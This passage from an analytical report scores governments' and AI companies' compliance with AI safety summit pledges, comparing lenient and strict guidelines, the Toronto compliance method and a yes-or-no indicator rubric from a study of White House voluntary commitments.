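The period runs for 263 days, from 23 May 2024, the day after the ministers' statement, to 9 February 2025, the day before the Paris summit. Toronto researchers have scored shorter periods. In *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Interim Compliance Report*, van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026) covered about six months, from 18 June to 28 December 2025, but they called the report interim and planned another for the full period between summits.

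The second period ends on 18 February 2026, the day before the date on the New Delhi Declaration. Toronto would not normally extend a period this way, because under its rules a promise that takes several years counts as a new commitment at the next summit only if leaders renew it or refer to it. Governments in Paris did not renew paragraph 1.2. The longer period is still useful, because few legislatures can pass a law in 263 days.

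### Scores for five governments

These are the scores under the lenient guideline.

| Government | Evidence to 9 February 2025 | Score | Evidence to 18 February 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act enters into force, August 2024 | +1 | Its duties for general-purpose models begin to apply, August 2025 | +1 |
| South Korea | National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act, 26 December 2024 | +1 | The Act takes effect, 22 January 2026 | +1 |
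| Japan | AI Safety Institute publishes a guide to safety evaluation, September 2024 | 0 | Parliament passes a law on promoting AI, 28 May 2025 | +1 |
| United Kingdom | King's Speech promises legislation on the most powerful models, 17 July 2024 | 0 | No bill has followed | 0 |
| United States | President Trump rescinds the executive order on AI, 20 January 2025 | −1 | California enacts SB 53, 29 September 2025 | 0 |
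| Average | | +0.2 (60%) | | +0.6 (80%) |

For the first period, the five scores (1, 1, 0, 0 and −1) add up to 1. The average is 0.2, which converts to (0.2 + 1) / 2 × 100 = 60%. For the longer period, the total is 3, the average 0.6 and the percentage 80%.

The EU's score is the most certain. EU governments gave the AI Act final approval the day before the ministers' statement, but it entered into force within the period. Even if it had entered into force earlier, the EU would score +1 under Toronto's rule on earlier action as long as it did not retreat. Kirton records a delay to the Act's implementation in November 2025, but that concerned high-risk uses of AI rather than the duties on general-purpose models.

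South Korea's law requires developers of the most powerful systems to identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, so it clearly qualifies if adopting a law is enough to count. Japan's guide covers little beyond testing AI systems, so a 0 is reasonable. Japan also had voluntary guidelines for businesses from April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit. Giving credit for leaving them in place would change Japan's 0 to +1 and raise the average for the first period from 60% to 70%. Japan's +1 for the longer period is also generous, because the new law lets the government investigate harmful cases and advise companies but contains no penalties.

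The American score is the hardest to assign. The rescinded order was the main federal framework for frontier models, so withdrawing it counts against the United States. But the American AI Safety Institute had published draft guidance on misuse in 2024, and the voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 outlasted the order, as Wang, Huang and colleagues note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. An assessor who gave more weight to these would choose 0, which also brings the average to 70%.

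In the longer period, the United States scores higher because action by a state or province counts towards compliance. The manual justifies this rule on the grounds that a federal government should not promise anything without its states' support. Here the rule credits the federal government with a law that California passed after Washington had abandoned its own approach. Without that credit, the American score stays at −1 and the average falls from 80% to 70%.

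Each of these changes moves one government's score by one step and the average by ten percentage points, because only five governments are scored. If all 28 endorsers of the ministers' statement were scored, one step would move the average by less than two points.

The strict guideline affects the result more than any single score does. By February 2025 the EU and South Korea had passed legal duties that did not yet apply, so both receive 0. Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States receive −1. The average is −0.6, or 20%. By February 2026 the duties applied in the EU and South Korea, so both receive +1. The United States receives 0 because California's law covered part of the country, and Japan and the United Kingdom remain at −1.

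| Guideline | To 9 February 2025 | To 18 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 60% | 80% |
| Strict | 20% | 50% |

The same five governments therefore score from 20% to 80% on one sentence, depending on the guideline. Both guidelines are defensible, though the ministers wrote "frameworks" and did not mention law, which favours the lenient one. A reader who sees only "80% compliance" cannot tell which guideline the assessor chose, so anyone who publishes such a score should publish the guideline before collecting the evidence.

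### Changing signatories, shared laws and uneven gaps

As in the comparison of the texts, a government should receive scores only for what it endorsed, so China would have no score for paragraph 1.2. The assessor should publish one average for all signatories of a text and another for the 19 countries and the EU on all four lists of signatories. If only the first average changes between summits, the cause is probably a change in who signed.

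European law can also inflate the average, because five EU countries endorsed the ministers' statement alongside the EU itself. The Toronto manual scores member states separately because they often carry out the same commitment differently, so the AI Act alone would produce six scores of +1. Adding the five countries to the example this way raises the first result from 60% to 80%, although nobody has done anything more. A shared law should count once in the average, with member states scored only for what they do themselves.

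Some signatories have no frontier developers, but paragraph 1.2 still applies to them because it also covers the deployment and use of models. If the guideline covered only rules on developers, scorers would either penalise these countries for lacking rules they hardly need or excuse them. Excusing them by awarding full marks would also inflate the average. In the study of the White House commitments, companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because several of them made no such systems and received the points automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84%.

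The uneven gaps between summits also distort comparisons, because a government assessed at the next summit would have had roughly half as long to act after Bletchley as after Paris. Scoring every commitment six and twelve months after its summit would solve this, but fixed dates also have arbitrary effects. Japan's parliament passed its law six days after the first anniversary of the ministers' statement, so a twelve-month assessment would have left Japan at 0 and the lenient average at 60%.

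### The threshold pledge scored two ways

The ministers' plan to identify severe-risk thresholds is a collective pledge, so country scores fit it poorly. As a precedent, G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Interim Compliance Report* (2024) scored countries individually on a promise that "we will work together" on international cooperation over AI. Argentina received 0, while Australia, China and India were among those with +1. Each country could keep that promise through its own diplomacy because it required no joint product, whereas the threshold pledge called for proposals before the Paris summit.

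In a country-by-country score, a government would receive +1 for putting forward a proposal in time, alone or with others, 0 for only working on thresholds with companies, academics or civil society, and −1 for doing neither. Britain receives 0 for the conference its AI Safety Institute held with GovAI in November 2024. The EU receives 0 because its code of practice, which developers and outside experts were helping to draft, addressed unacceptable levels of risk. Japan, South Korea and the United States receive 0 through the OECD, which ran a consultation and an expert survey on thresholds. The average for the five is 0, or 50%.

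Giving credit for OECD membership is generous, but the manual counts "inclusion in an institution" as a form of compliance, ranked above a speech and below spending money. Under this rule, 18 of the 28 endorsers (17 OECD countries and the EU) score 0, and the other ten score −1. The average is −10/28, or about −0.36, which converts to 32%.

The joint score depends on whether the governments produced proposals before the Paris summit. No public document contains any, and the Prime Minister of Canada's copy of the Paris statement mentions none, so the score is −1, or 0%.

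Two of the manual's rules conflict here. One gives more weight to whatever comes first in a commitment, and the ministers put collaboration first. Under that rule, the group did part of what it promised and scores 0, or 50%. The other gives more weight to the most specific element, especially one with a timetable, which here is the proposals. The second rule suits this pledge better because the ministers planned to collaborate in order to identify thresholds.

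The joint score is also more informative. If Britain, Japan and South Korea had published a joint proposal in January 2025, the pledge would have been met and the joint score would have risen from −1 to +1. The three countries' own scores would have risen from 0 to +1, but the average for the 28 endorsers would have risen only from 32% to 38%. If all 28 governments had instead sent an official to an OECD workshop, the average would have been 50% even if they had produced no threshold.

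Country scores still help show who took part in the work. They should appear beside the joint score as a list of contributors, because averaging the two would hide whether the product exists. The same applies to the research network and the scientific reports, which a few governments can deliver on behalf of many.

### A yes-or-no rubric for companies

Companies' pledges need a separate table, since companies do not pass laws and the Toronto manual treats their action as a secondary form of compliance. A 2025 study by Wang and colleagues offers an alternative. It covers 16 companies that made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, and splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The commitment to protect model weights, for example, becomes three questions: whether the company describes its cybersecurity for them, has a programme to detect insider threats,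 and limits staff access.

Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, using only information the companies had published by 31 December 2024. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement. But the two researchers would agree about 50% of the time by chance if each answered "yes" roughly as often as "yes" appears in the final scores. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would then be about 0.51, below the usual band for "substantial".

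The scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI, with an average of 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. The paper gives two averages for that commitment, 17% and 23%, but the company results it describes fit only the 17% figure.

| | Toronto method | White House study |
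|---|---|---|
| Unit | One commitment | One indicator, with two to seven per commitment |
| Marks | −1, 0 or +1 | 0 or 1 |
| Meaning of 50% | Could be partial compliance throughout | Half the indicators met |
| No evidence found | −1 | 0 |
| Action against the promise | −1 | No separate mark |

Percentages in the White House study are easier to interpret than Toronto scores. OpenAI's 83% means it met 25 of the 30 indicators, whereas a Toronto score of 83% could result from many combinations of full and partial compliance. Changing one answer also moves a company's score by only about three points.

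The yes-or-no scale has its own weaknesses. It cannot record that a company acted against its promise. Meta, for example, received the point on protecting children for its work with two charities, although Wang and colleagues say that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The indicators also count equally, so public reporting, which has seven indicators, affects the total more than protecting model weights, which has three. Since companies supply all the evidence, a company that takes good precautions but doesn't disclose them scores zero.

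Separate indicators would suit the Seoul commitments better than a single mark. By the figures in the ITU's report, six of the original 16 companies met the commitments, four partly met them and six fell short. On the Toronto scale, those results average 0, or 50%, which shows little about what was missing. Indicators could divide the promise to stop in paragraph IV into three questions: does the framework explain what the company will do at a threshold, does it promise to stop if safeguards fail, and is that promise free of conditions about competitors? Anthropic's February 2026 revision would have changed the last answer to "no" without affecting the company's marks for publishing a framework.

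Wang and colleagues recommend that governments write precise commitments, fit them to what each company does, and have companies report publicly, perhaps six months later. They praise a web page on which Anthropic lists its commitments, including those from Seoul, and links each to what it has done. A ministry could publish a similar page for its own summit pledges. This would save assessors much of the search for evidence and show which pledges the government had no action to report on.
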